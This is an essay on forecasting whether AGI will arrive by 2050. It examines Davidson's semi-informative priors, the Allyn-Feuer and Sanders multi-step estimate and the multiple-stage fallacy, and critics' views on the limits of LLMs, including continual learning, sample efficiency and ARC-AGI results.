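Precise forecasts that turned out roughly right tend to be about things that change slowly. A 1980 forecast put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and it was about 6.1 billion. This accuracy is little evidence of how well people can predict when something will be invented.

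Nobody has reliable data on how often 25-year forecasts of breakthroughs come true. The closest evidence comes from Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who asked experts for political and economic forecasts over periods of one to 25 years. When he published his book on the project in 2005, most of the long-term forecasts he could score covered only three to five years. Accuracy had already fallen towards chance over those periods, though less steeply than Muehlhauser had assumed from the way people cite the result. After the 25-year forecasts came due, Tetlock and colleagues reported in 2023 that specialists had beaten generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not changes to national borders.

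A sceptic can fairly distrust forecasts about 2050, but the same distrust applies to the forecast that AGI won't exist by then. If nobody can see 25 years ahead, a 1% probability of AGI by 2050 is as hard to defend as a 99% probability.

### What a missed date proves

Suppose that in 1965 a forecaster gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 and, if it did, a 10% chance of arriving by 1985, the date Simon predicted. Then 1985 passes without AGI. The probability of this was 0.9 if AGI is coming by 2050 and 1.0 if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, her new probability of AGI by 2050 is (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1.0), or about 47%. For Simon's failed prediction to lower it to 10%, she would have needed to start with an 89% chance of AGI by 1985, given AGI by 2050.

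A prediction that AGI would arrive in 1985 was almost as likely to fail if AGI comes in 2045 as if it comes in 2145.

She would have reached 47% even if Simon had never said anything, because what she learned was that 1985 had passed without AGI. A list of fifteen failed predictions therefore doesn't count as fifteen separate pieces of evidence against AGI, though the years without AGI can add up. If she had spread her 50% evenly over the 85 years from 1966 to 2050, she would now be down to about 22%, since only 24 of those years are left. Hardly anyone would have spread it evenly, since the computers of 1966 were so weak, but the example shows that elapsed time can matter much more than the number of failed predictions.

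Missed dates are evidence about the people who set them. If researchers would say "twenty years" whatever the facts were, their saying it is not evidence for or against AGI being twenty years away, and we are left with whatever we would have believed without asking them.

### A starting probability

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) tried to estimate a prior for AGI, meaning the probability someone would give it before looking at the detailed evidence. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956 and had since learned only how much effort was going into AI each year and that nobody had built AGI yet. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. This definition leaves out physical work, so it is easier to meet than one that covers the full range of human jobs.

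Davidson treats each year of research as a trial that might produce AGI. The chance of success is unknown but the same in every trial, and each failure is a reason to think it is lower. He mainly starts counting from 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field. The calculation also requires a first-trial probability, p, the chance that the first year of research would succeed.

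The simplest choice for p is 1/2, which gives Laplace's rule of succession. Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if we know only that it has risen every day so far. His answer amounts to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record and taking the fraction of successes. Other values of p correspond to adding one imaginary success and b imaginary failures, where b = 1/p − 1.

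After m real failures, the next trial has a chance of 1/(b + m + 1) of succeeding and (b + m)/(b + m + 1) of failing. To get the chance that the next n trials all fail, one multiplies n fractions of this kind. Each denominator cancels the next numerator, leaving (b + m)/(b + m + n). So the chance of at least one success is

n / (b + m + n).

The 70 years from 1956 to 2026 count as 70 failures, and 24 years remain until the end of 2050. If p = 1/2, then b = 1 and the chance of AGI by 2050 is 24/95, or 25%. If p = 1/300, then b = 299 and the chance is 24/393, or 6%.

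Laplace's rule is a bad choice here, as Davidson explains. It implies that the researchers at Dartmouth should have expected a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. The result also depends on the length of a trial, and with monthly trials the ten-year figure rises to 99%. People use the rule informally when they say that AI research has gone seventy years without AGI, so it will probably take another seventy. Davidson compares this to guessing that a building that has stood for a month will stand for one more. We know that buildings usually last longer than that and that ambitious research projects rarely succeed at once.

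### Where the first-trial probability comes from

To choose a better p, Davidson used four reference classes, which are sets of past cases that resemble AGI in some way.

- **Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build.** Davidson lists 11 successes, with a median time to completion of 75 years. He gives this class the most weight and takes from it a cautious estimate of 1/300 and an optimistic one of 1/50. A list of successes can't include fusion, and he lowered the cautious estimate to allow for that sort of bias.
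- **Technologies that transformed work and society.** He counts two, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions. Since technology advances much faster now than in ancient times, he weights recent years more heavily, and gets a p below 1/130.
- **Other transformative technologies that people are working on now.** If each of them had a high p, we would expect far more breakthroughs per decade than we get. This suggests a p below 1/100.
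- **Notable mathematical conjectures.** Mathematicians have settled these at a rate of about 1 in 170 per year. Davidson has the best data for this class, but thinks it resembles AGI least.

He calls all four arguments fairly weak. Together they lead him to a p between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his best single guess. The choice matters more than anything else in the calculation:

| First-trial probability | Yearly chance after 70 failures | Chance of AGI by 2050 |
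|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1/72 | 25% |
| 1/50 | 1/120 | 17% |
| 1/100 | 1/170 | 12% |
| 1/300 | 1/370 | 6% |
| 1/1000 | 1/1070 | 2% |
| 1/3000 | 1/3070 | 0.8% |

Seventy years of failure to build AGI should greatly lower the estimate of someone who began with Laplace's rule, which gives a 1/2 chance of success in the first year. They should hardly change the estimate of someone who began at 1/1000, because she expected failure all along. If she now puts the chance of AGI by 2050 at 2%, that is almost entirely because of her starting assumption. This weakens the common sceptical argument that past failures make AGI by 2050 very unlikely. Davidson found the same for 2036, concluding that the failures so far can't justify a very low probability and that anyone who holds one must have thought from the outset that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

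With yearly trials from 1956, the method used in the table also can't give AGI much more than a 25% chance by 2050, whatever the value of p, because the 24 years left are only about a quarter of the 94 from 1956 to 2050. Anyone who thinks AGI is more likely than that has to rely on something other than the passing of time.

The start date matters less than one might expect. People have wanted to automate their work since ancient times, and counting from 5000 BC with p = 1/100 cuts the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8.9% to 0.2%. But far less research was done in an ancient year than in a recent one, and when Davidson weighted each year by population, economic growth or technological progress, the chance rose to between 4% and 5%. Starting in 2000, when computing power comparable to a brain's first became affordable, raises it to 12%.

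### Counting researchers and computing power

Counting calendar years ignores how much research is done in each one, so Davidson also tried defining a trial as a 1% increase in all the researcher-years ever spent on AI. Research fields typically grow by about 4.3% a year, but he estimated that AI was growing by about 11%, so each year of AI research counts as roughly two and a half years in a typical field. By 2020 AI had gone through about 160 of these typical years, and the 16 years to 2036 would add another 40. With p = 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 40/(299 + 160 + 40), or 8%, about double the 4% he gets from calendar years. The chance rises less than two-and-a-half-fold because faster growth also means more past failures.

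The same calculation from 2026 to 2050 gives about 11% if the growth continues. It gives about 8% if growth drops back to 4.3% after 2036, as Davidson assumes in his longer projections.

In another version, a trial is a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest training run so far. Davidson estimates that this computing power grew by nearly eighteen factors of ten between 1956 and 2020. He expected another three by 2036 if the largest run then cost $100 million, or six if it cost $100 billion. The lower figure was out of date by 2023, when Sam Altman said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million to train. This version gives a 15% chance of AGI by 2036, partly because Davidson puts half the weight on variants in which nobody could seriously attempt AGI until computers were powerful enough.

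He then combined the versions, gave some weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible, and reduced the weight of any version that had made AGI before 2020 look likely. His totals in 2021 were:

| AGI by | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | 1–18% |
| 2060 | 13% | 3–25% |
| 2100 | 20% | 5–35% |

Epoch AI's *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2022) adds that the same distribution gives about an 11% chance of AGI by 2050 and reaches 50% only after 2100. These figures are now slightly too high because more years have passed without AGI. Davidson calculated that his 8% for 2036 would fall to 4.6% if there was still no AGI by 2025. The same adjustment lowers the 11% for 2050 to roughly 8%.

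### Which past cases?

Davidson's reviewers suggested other reference classes. One was ancient human ambitions, such as immortality, teleportation, turning lead into gold cheaply and flying to the Moon. This class makes AGI look very unlikely, although people have flown to the Moon. Another was the time between the first idea for a technology and its realisation, which for computers was about a century, from Charles Babbage's designs to Turing's work. No rule determines which class AGI belongs in, and each gives a different estimate.

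Forecasts of economic growth can depend heavily on how much history they use, though they bear on transformative AI and not on whether AGI will exist. Karnofsky notes that the world economy has grown by a few percent a year for two centuries, which makes an explosion of growth look very unlikely. Over thousands of years, however, growth has mostly been speeding up, and one projection of that longer trend puts the explosion between 2043 and 2065.

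A rate can also go out of date when the process behind it changes. The rate of 1 in 170 a year for notable conjectures comes from mathematicians who worked without AI, and it would be odd to keep using it now that AI produces new results in number theory. The 75-year figure for past technologies may go out of date in the same way if AI keeps taking over more of the research on AI.

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* called the method useless because research has no clear "first trial" to which a sensible probability could be assigned. Research is indeed not a series of yearly random trials, but Davidson argues that his results depend much more on the inputs than on the assumption of repeated trials. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. After about fifty years of research, these models gave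 yearly chances of success within a factor of two of his own. This answers part of the objection, but the first-trial probability, p, is still partly a guess. Davidson admits that it could reasonably be off by a factor of three in either direction, which would change the 6% estimate for 2050 to anywhere between 2% and 12%.

### Adding what people have learned

Davidson's imaginary person has never seen an AI system and doesn't know whether the best one can play noughts and crosses or pass a bar exam. In his shorter summary, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, Davidson says that his figures are not meant as all-things-considered probabilities. They are a starting point for a forecast, which also has to take into account what is known about AI itself.

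A probability of 8% is odds of about 1 to 11.5, and the 40% by 2050 that follows from the expert panel's answers in 2026 is odds of 1 to 1.5. Moving from 8% to 40% requires that what people have seen of AI be about eight times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2050 as in a world where it doesn't. If it is only three times as likely, the result is about 20%. Someone who starts at 8% can end up below 5%, which is what "almost certainly not" requires, only by treating progress so far as evidence *against* AGI by 2050. Someone who starts at 2% is already below 5%, but evidence that is three times as likely if AGI is coming would raise her above it.

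A ratio well above one seems right, though eight is a matter of judgment. If AGI were several centuries away, it would be surprising for the field to have gone in seven years from programs that could barely write a paragraph to ones that solve very difficult mathematics problems. The best counterargument comes from chess. In 1957 many people would have taken a world-champion chess computer as a sign that general intelligence was near, but when Deep Blue reached that level in 1997, it could do nothing else. People have misjudged what an impressive result implies before, and may be doing so now. However, a single model now proves theorems, writes software and finds security flaws, and that breadth is much closer to what AGI requires.

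Karnofsky cites Davidson's 13% for 2060 as a starting point, then draws on other arguments as well to reach about a 50% chance of transformative AI by that year. He may have moved too far, but he did consider evidence beyond the starting estimate. Careless sceptics argue that breakthroughs on this scale are rare, so AGI by 2050 has a chance of a few percent, and they stop there without accounting for progress in AI since 1956.

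The other careless way to argue from past predictions is to choose only the cases that support one's view. A sceptic cites Simon, Minsky and fusion, where the predictions were too optimistic, and leaves out the Wright brothers and Go, where success came sooner than many experts expected. Believers cite the second group and leave out the first.

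## Does a long list of necessary steps make AGI unlikely?

Another common argument, unlike those from base rates, starts with how AGI would be built. Forecasters list everything that has to go right, give each item a probability, and multiply the probabilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) did this with ten items in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* and got 0.4%.

Sanders has a doctorate in applied physics, worked as a research engineer at OpenAI and placed well in several forecasting tournaments. Allyn-Feuer ran AI products at the drug company GSK. They wrote the paper for an essay contest held by Open Philanthropy, whose judges had put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. Both think AGI is possible, and their method gives it a 41% chance of arriving by 2100.

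### Ten steps to 0.4%

The contest defined AGI as AI that people can quickly train to do nearly all valuable tasks at roughly human cost or less. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call this "transformative AGI". They require it to be in large-scale use before 2043, at a cost of at most $25 an hour including training and any robot body. An AI that matched people at everything but cost $1,000 an hour would not count.

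They intend each figure below as conditional, meaning the chance that a step succeeds if all the steps above it have.

| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms AGI needs | 60% | 85% |
| AGI learns tasks faster than people do | 40% | not needed |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Companies mass-produce cheap, capable robots | 60% | 90% |
| Chip and electricity production grows enough | 46% | 99% |
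| Regulation doesn't delay it past the date | 70% | 90% |
| AI itself doesn't cause such a delay | 90% | 95% |
| War doesn't | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics don't | 90% | 95% |
| Economic depression doesn't | 95% | 98% |
| All of these | 0.4% | 41% |

The step on running costs lowers the combined probability the most. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the human brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second, the top of the range an earlier review found plausible. They rely on an experiment in which researchers needed an artificial network of about 1,000 units to imitate one brain cell, and they assume that a cell computes about 100 times a second whether or not it fires. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, performed about 10¹⁵ useful calculations a second for perhaps $2.50 an hour. By the paper's estimate, matching a brain would have taken about 100,000 to 1 million chips and cost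 $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour.

They conclude that the price has to fall about 100,000-fold, and they expect better chips to provide a factor of only 10 to 100. The rest has to come from AGI needing less computing power than a brain. Since nobody knows how much it will need, they give a 10% chance to each of ten possibilities, from a hundred-thousandth of a brain or less to a hundred thousand brains or more. Combining this with the chances of better chips gives a 16% chance that the price falls far enough.

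The 40% for learning is based on how people acquire skills, which is by trial and error. An AI chef that adjusts its recipe after every soufflé can't make a hundred of them any faster than a human chef can. If the algorithms arrive in the late 2030s, AGI would have no time for a twenty-year apprenticeship and would have to learn from simulations, recordings of people at work, or many copies practising at once.

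A $200,000 robot that lasts 20,000 hours costs $10 an hour, which leaves $15 of a $25 hourly budget for computing. Factories might have to make 40 million of these robots a year. Doing a tenth of the world's work might also take from 300,000 to 30 million wafers (the silicon discs from which factories cut chips), and training the AI might take up to a billion.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders explain that their 2043 estimate is low because the deadline is close. They expect "stunning advancements" before then, possibly including AGI that is too expensive or too scarce to transform the economy. A sceptic who cites their paper to show that AGI won't exist by 2050 is therefore using an estimate for an earlier date and a different event. If we leave out the two steps about running costs and the supply of chips and power, their remaining estimates multiply to about 5% by 2043.

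### What has changed since 2023

Some of the estimates now look too low. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote that GPT-4 had little ability to plan, reflect or search, and could not keep learning over time. GPT-6 Astra can find new security flaws, which almost certainly requires planning and searching. But GPT-5's long-term memory was still weak in 2025, and Astra still often guesses. A probability above 60% for the algorithms now seems reasonable, but one close to 100% does not.

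Later developments have weakened the worry about slow learning the most, at least for work done on a computer. OpenAI was founded in 2015, so Astra can't have taken decades to learn mathematics. Astra also learned ARC Prize's unfamiliar games efficiently. The worry still applies to jobs where practice is slow and recorded data is scarce, such as running a summer camp.

Running costs are harder to judge. If professional-level work needed as much computing power as the paper attributes to a brain, each copy of a model would occupy 100,000 chips, and nobody could sell it to ordinary customers. But AI companies do sell models that write software and prove theorems, so the work these models do well must need far less computing power than that. The requirement for the work they do badly is unknown. Prices also vary a lot between tasks, as Astra's expensive run on those games showed.

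Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought it might be extremely hard for a single company to raise $100 billion for a speculative project like AGI. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta each plan more than that in capital spending in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). Not all of that money is for AI, and none of the companies is putting its whole budget into one model.

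They also treated Anthropic's valuation of about $4 billion in early 2023 as a sign that informed investors did not expect transformative AGI by 2043. They reasoned that a 10% chance of capturing 10% of AGI's value for ten years would be worth about $10 trillion. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) that the company was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading. By the same reasoning, investors have become much more optimistic about AGI, although they may be betting on profitable products that fall short of it.

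No war, pandemic, depression or law has stopped the work so far, but 16 of the 20 years remain.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

In 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver described six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each, and so about a 2% chance overall, but Trump won. The error is clearest at the last stage. Anyone who had watched Trump survive the first five would have realised that Silver had underestimated him, and would have given him more than a 50% chance at the sixth.

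Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, calls this kind of mistake the multiple-stage fallacy. The blogger jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes his definition, which has three main parts:

- People multiply the probabilities they would give each step today, when they should assume that every earlier step has succeeded. Even people who know this tend to adjust too little, because imagining a surprise changes their minds less than seeing one.
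- People leave out alternative routes, so some steps on the list may not be necessary.
- People tend to choose middling probabilities, so a longer list gives a lower answer. A motivated sceptic will be tempted to add steps.

Multiplying ten steps at 60% each gives 0.6¹⁰, or 0.6%. At 80% each the result is 11%, and at 90% it is 35%. Hardly anyone could defend choosing 80% over 90% for a step like "companies mass-produce cheap robots", yet using 90% instead of 80% for all ten steps more than triples the result.

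Failing to condition on earlier steps can matter just as much. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI progress will be either fast or slow, with equal chances. Five technical steps each have a 90% chance of success if progress is fast and 30% if it is slow, so on average each has a 60% chance. Multiplying the averages gives 0.6⁵, or 8%. But the steps tend to succeed or fail together, so the right answer is the average of 0.9⁵ and 0.3⁵, which is 30%.

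Allyn-Feuer and Sanders discuss Silver's mistake themselves and say that their probabilities are conditional. For example, they assume that in a world on course for AGI, people build chip factories and power plants much faster than they do today, and that war and regulation are more likely. They offer the 41% for 2100 as proof that the method can produce a high number.

They follow their own rule only in part. They are almost certain that if AGI becomes cheap by 2043, it will be because it needs far less computing power than a brain. In more than 60% of the cases in which their cost step succeeds, the computing requirement is the smallest one they considered. AGI that needs less computing power also needs fewer chips. Yet in the step on chips and power, they give equal weight to seven levels of demand, the highest being more than a billion wafers. That may make sense if training is very expensive,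 but it is hard to reconcile with the result they just assumed.

The war step has a similar flaw. Most of the risk comes from a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where factories made 92% of the most advanced chips in 2019. But by that point in the list, the world has already expanded chip production enormously, and probably not all of it in Taiwan.

The list also has five steps for events that could slow AGI down and none for events that could speed it up. Such events might include an international race, a boom in investment, or a scientific breakthrough made by an expensive early AGI. If each independently had a 5% chance of both happening and being enough to bring transformative AGI by 2043, the chance that at least one would do so would be 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. Five percent may be too high, since a world decades behind schedule would need an enormous acceleration. But even at 1% each, they would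 raise the paper's 0.4% to more than 3%.

### In defence of multiplying

The product rule still holds. The probability that A, B and C all happen is P(A) × P(B, given A) × P(C, given A and B), whatever the events are. Some defenders of the method complain of a "multiple-stage fallacy fallacy", in which people dismiss any long multiplication without finding a mistake in it. To refute such a calculation, a critic has to show that a step is unnecessary or a probability is too low.

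jefftk had a personal reason to defend the method, because Yudkowsky had used one of his posts as an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. The post estimated the chance that cryonics works, meaning that future technology can revive people frozen after death. jefftk answers that his probabilities were conditional and that he knew of no other route likely enough to matter. Nor was he a motivated sceptic. He wanted cryonics to work, and had decided in advance how high a probability would persuade him to sign up. He does admit that his first version had so many categories of "other" failure that they came to 75% between them.

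He also points out that businesses often estimate how many website visitors will become customers by multiplying the share who get through each stage, and that these estimates do fairly well. He thinks two bad examples are too few to condemn a method, which is fair. However, a business can measure these shares because thousands of people try every day. The sales example shows that multiplying works when the inputs are good, but nobody has comparable data for the steps to AGI.

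Listing the steps still lets a reader who disagrees with 0.4% see which figure to dispute, which a single overall guess would not. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders published a calculator so that people could enter their own figures, but they warn that it is hard to reach 10%. Someone who assumes that every software step will succeed and that none of the five possible delays will happen still gets 0.16 × 0.6 × 0.46, or 4%.

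### The mirror error

Believers can make the opposite mistake by listing ways to succeed. They say AGI might come from bigger language models, better memory, trial-and-error learning, a copy of the human brain, or AI that designs its own successor, so surely one of these will work. If ten independent routes each have a 20% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. People rarely do this calculation, and more often say that there are many paths to AGI and leave the listener to conclude that it is almost certain.

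The calculation assumes the routes are independent, but most of them need huge amounts of computing power, money and skilled researchers. If all ten depend on a supply of chips that has only a 50% chance of materialising, the chance of reaching AGI by any of them can't exceed 50%, and adding more routes that need the same chips doesn't raise that limit. The 20% figures can also be too high, because people are reluctant to give a route that sounds plausible only a 1% chance. A sceptic's figures can be too low because people are also reluctant to give a step that sounds difficult a 99% chance.

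How someone divides up the possibilities can have the same effect without any multiplication. In an appendix, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders describe 20 futures without transformative AGI and two with it, and suggest that 2 out of 22, or 9%, might be a neutral starting guess. They acknowledge that a list of 20 successes and two failures would have given 91%.

### A fairer multiplication

A sound decomposition defines the event and date exactly. It has few steps, and success is impossible, or nearly so, without each of them. Steps that share a cause are either combined or given probabilities that actually assume the earlier steps succeeded. It also accounts for events that could speed up progress and includes a test of how much the answer changes when the inputs change slightly.

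The table below applies such a test to the paper's figures, with the five possible delays combined into one row. The last column extends the changed figures to the end of 2050, using values between those for 2043 and the paper's own for 2100.

| Step | Paper, 2043 | Changed, 2043 | Changed, end of 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 60% | 75% | 80% |
| Fast learning | 40% | 70% | 85% |
| Less than $25 an hour | 16% | 37% | 50% |
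| Robots | 60% | 75% | 85% |
| Chips and power | 46% | 60% | 80% |
| No fatal delay | 38% | 43% | 50% |
| All of these | 0.4% | 3.8% | 12% |

The changes for algorithms and learning reflect AI progress since 2023. Increasing the chance that AGI needs at most about a thousandth of a brain's computing power from 20% to 50%, while keeping the paper's chip forecast, raises the cost figure from 16% to 37%. Robots become more likely because people can use cheap human-level AI to design and control them. The figure for chips and power rises because AGI that is cheap to run needs fewer chips, and the figure for delays rises only because the war step goes from 70% to 80%.

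No figure for 2043 rises by more than 30 percentage points, but the combined probability is more than nine times higher. The paper's "<1%" therefore depends on small differences between estimates that nobody can make precisely. Its broader claim holds up better, because even with the changes, AI that does nearly all work for $25 an hour on a large scale is unlikely by 2043 and has only about a one-in-eight chance by the end of 2050.

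If AGI only has to exist, it doesn't have to be cheap or plentiful, so the steps for running costs and for chips and power can be left out. The remaining four figures in the last column multiply to about 29%. Lowering each of them by ten percentage points gives about 16%. To get below 5%, the four would have to average about 47%.

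## Is an idea missing that could take decades to find?

The last calculation gave an 80% chance that someone will have invented the algorithms for AGI by the end of 2050. Many sceptics would put it far lower, because they think that large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and GPT-6 Astra, lack something that more computing power and data can't supply. To conclude from this that there will be no AGI by 2050, they need to show both that current methods will never reach AGI, however far companies scale them up, and that the missing idea will take more than 24 years to find and develop. Most sceptics argue only for the limits of current methods, and the AAAI survey asked only about those limits.

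### When the critics expect AGI

The best-known critics of LLMs disagree about what is missing, but few of them expect AGI to take until 2050.

| Critic | What LLMs lack | When AGI might come |
|---|---|---|
| Steven Byrnes, AI safety researcher | Learning that continues after training | "Probably 5–25 years" (2025) |
| Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning | Learning from the results of their own actions | 25% by 2030, 50% by 2040 (before ChatGPT) |
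| François Chollet, co-founder of ARC Prize | Learning new skills from few examples | About five years (2025) |
| Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist | A model of the physical world | Several years to a decade (2024) |
| Gary Marcus | Reliable reasoning | Not by the end of 2029 (2022) |
| Dwarkesh Patel, podcaster | Learning on the job | "The next decade or two" (2025) |

Only Byrnes's range, 5 to 25 years, reaches 2050. He explains it in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), where he expects a new kind of AI, modelled on the brain, to replace LLMs. He tells people who find the range too short that going from the first LLMs to GPT-4 took five years, and people who find it too long that 2050 isn't far enough away to rule out. He also says that it could take longer and that nobody knows. Marcus's date comes from a bet he offered Elon Musk about the 2020s, so it doesn't rule out AGI by 2050.

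Chollet even thinks LLMs have slowed the field down. In *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*, Afifi-Sabet (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". That is a serious complaint, but a delay of that length matters mainly to someone who thinks AGI is fairly close.

### Learning after training

An LLM is a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights by having the model predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, and then train it further by rewarding good answers. After that they freeze the weights and release the model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that a model doesn't learn while users are talking to it. A new employee gets better over months, but an LLM begins every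 conversation with the same weights. All it knows about the job beyond its training is in its context window, the text it can read at one time, which may include notes it wrote earlier.

Byrnes argues that giving an LLM notes can't replace changing its weights. In the discussion under his *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026), he imagines training an LLM on text with every trace of linear algebra removed, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context window. He predicts that it couldn't solve hard problems that go beyond the books.

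His reason is that a model can take only a limited number of steps in sequence, because it produces each word by passing information through a fixed number of layers. Eigenvectors make sense only to someone who understands matrix multiplication, which requires understanding matrices, so the model would have to build up the whole subject within one pass. It starts again for the next word, with the same weights. A student who spends months on the textbook changes her brain as she goes, and a page that meant nothing to her at first eventually becomes easy to read.

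The main reply is that a model can carry its progress into the next pass by writing it down. If it worked out a good way to think about matrices and put that into words, its early layers could use the idea on the next pass and its later layers could build on it. Developers could train models to write such notes well. Byrnes answers that the notes would just be another textbook, and that no textbook would be good enough. Nobody had run the experiment at the time of this exchange, so neither side could settle the question.

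Even if Byrnes is right about models that learn by reading, his argument doesn't rule out a system that retrains itself on what it has read. In February 2026, Sakana AI, a Japanese company, published a method in which a second network turns a document directly into a small change to an LLM's weights. Byrnes doesn't count this as real continual learning. He also doubts that anyone can turn LLMs into real continual learners, but he gives that as an opinion and leaves the argument for another time.

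Mathematics offers an indirect test. Byrnes thinks LLMs are good at using concepts already in their training text and bad at inventing new ones. In *Foom & Doom 1* he gave the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, as an example of a problem that no one had solved but that might still have an elegant solution. Seventeen months later Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, 2026). If the proof needed new concepts and Claude supplied them, Byrnes is wrong about something important. If Claude combined known ideas at a length no human could manage, Byrnes can keep his view. The first version was 17 million lines of computer-checked code, but a proof that long is consistent with either explanation.

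People inside the companies think continual learning is a smaller problem. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Dario Amodei's remark that it may be "not as difficult as it seems" and reports that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. With a few weeks of the year left, Douglas's prediction looks too optimistic. *Prosaic Continual Learning* more modestly forecast that written memory and summaries of earlier work would become quite useful over 2026 and 2027 without changing the weights, which is closer to what happened. This still isn't the same as learning a job the way an employee does.

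In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton argued that search and learning, general methods that exploit growing computing power, always end up beating methods that build in human knowledge. People often quote the essay in defence of LLMs, but according to a summary on youngju.dev (2026), Sutton himself isn't satisfied with them. They learn on a huge scale, but from a finite stock of human writing, and they create little new data by acting in the world. According to the notes in RDCO's *Richard Sutton on Dwarkesh Patel* (2026), he thinks an agent needs four parts: a policy (what to do), a value function (how well things are going), perception, and a model of what its actions will cause.

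The criticism that language models don't learn from results was stronger before reasoning models. Since 2024, companies have trained models by letting them attempt problems many times and rewarding the attempts that succeed. Byrnes argues in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026) that their abilities still come mostly from imitating text. One commenter thinks models get their basic concepts from text and rewards then reshape those concepts to varying degrees. Nobody has a good way to measure how much imitation and rewards each contribute. Training with rewards works best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and a computer can't do that for most office work.

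### Learning from few examples

Chollet measures intelligence by how efficiently a system picks up new skills. On this view, a model that can do a thousand things because it has practised each of them isn't especially intelligent. His tests are meant to measure this efficiency. In ARC-AGI-2, a system has to work out the rule behind a few coloured grids, and ARC-AGI-3 uses the unfamiliar games on which GPT-6 Astra did so well.

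According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no instructions solved all 135 games, and an AI's score on each level is the number of human moves divided by the number of AI moves, squared and capped at 100%. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. An AI that takes ten times as many moves gets 1%, so trying everything until something works scores very little.

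These are the scores in ARC Prize's official set-up during 2026:

| Month | Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra has since reached 100% with a special set-up. He also reports that in the foundation's contest, whose winning programs run offline, the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year.

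Some of this improvement is probably due to practice. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games, Opus 5 only tied with Fable 5 and another model, and it did worse than the older Opus 4.8 when a game combined its rules in a less familiar way. Models seem to have become much better at learning new games in 2026, though by less than the ARC scores suggest.

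Playing an unfamiliar game well is easier than learning a trade from scratch. Patel (2026), in *The sample efficiency black hole*, doubts that companies have made much progress in training models on less data, and thinks they have mostly broadened and improved the data. People often illustrate the gap between human and machine learning with driving, since a teenager learns in about thirty hours and a self-driving car needs vastly more. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026) objects that the teenager has already had about two decades of other experience, and that the thirty hours are only the final adjustment. Byrnes accepts that the comparison is unfair.

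The objection is good, but people still learn language from far fewer words than models do. Someone who heard or read 50,000 words a day would take in 365 million by age twenty, while recent models train on trillions.

It is less clear that AGI has to close this gap. One reader of the blog Astral Codex Ten imagined an AI that learned a hundred times more slowly than a person, so that an employer had to show it a task 500 to 1,000 times instead of five or ten. No employer would accept that, but a company can collect 1,000 examples from 1,000 customers and let every copy of the model learn from them. This would work for tasks that many firms share, but not for the habits of one particular office.

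### Models of the world and reliable reasoning

LeCun thinks text contains too little information about the physical world. He has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about fifty times as much data through the eyes as the largest LLMs had been trained on by early 2024. He wants AI to learn a "world model" from video and other sensory data, meaning an ability to predict what will happen next and what an action will change.

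In May 2026 there was good evidence that LLMs could notice what single actions did but were bad at combining them. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes ARC Prize's study of 160 games played by GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. In one game, Opus 4.7 knew after six moves that one action rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to line up the container before pouring.

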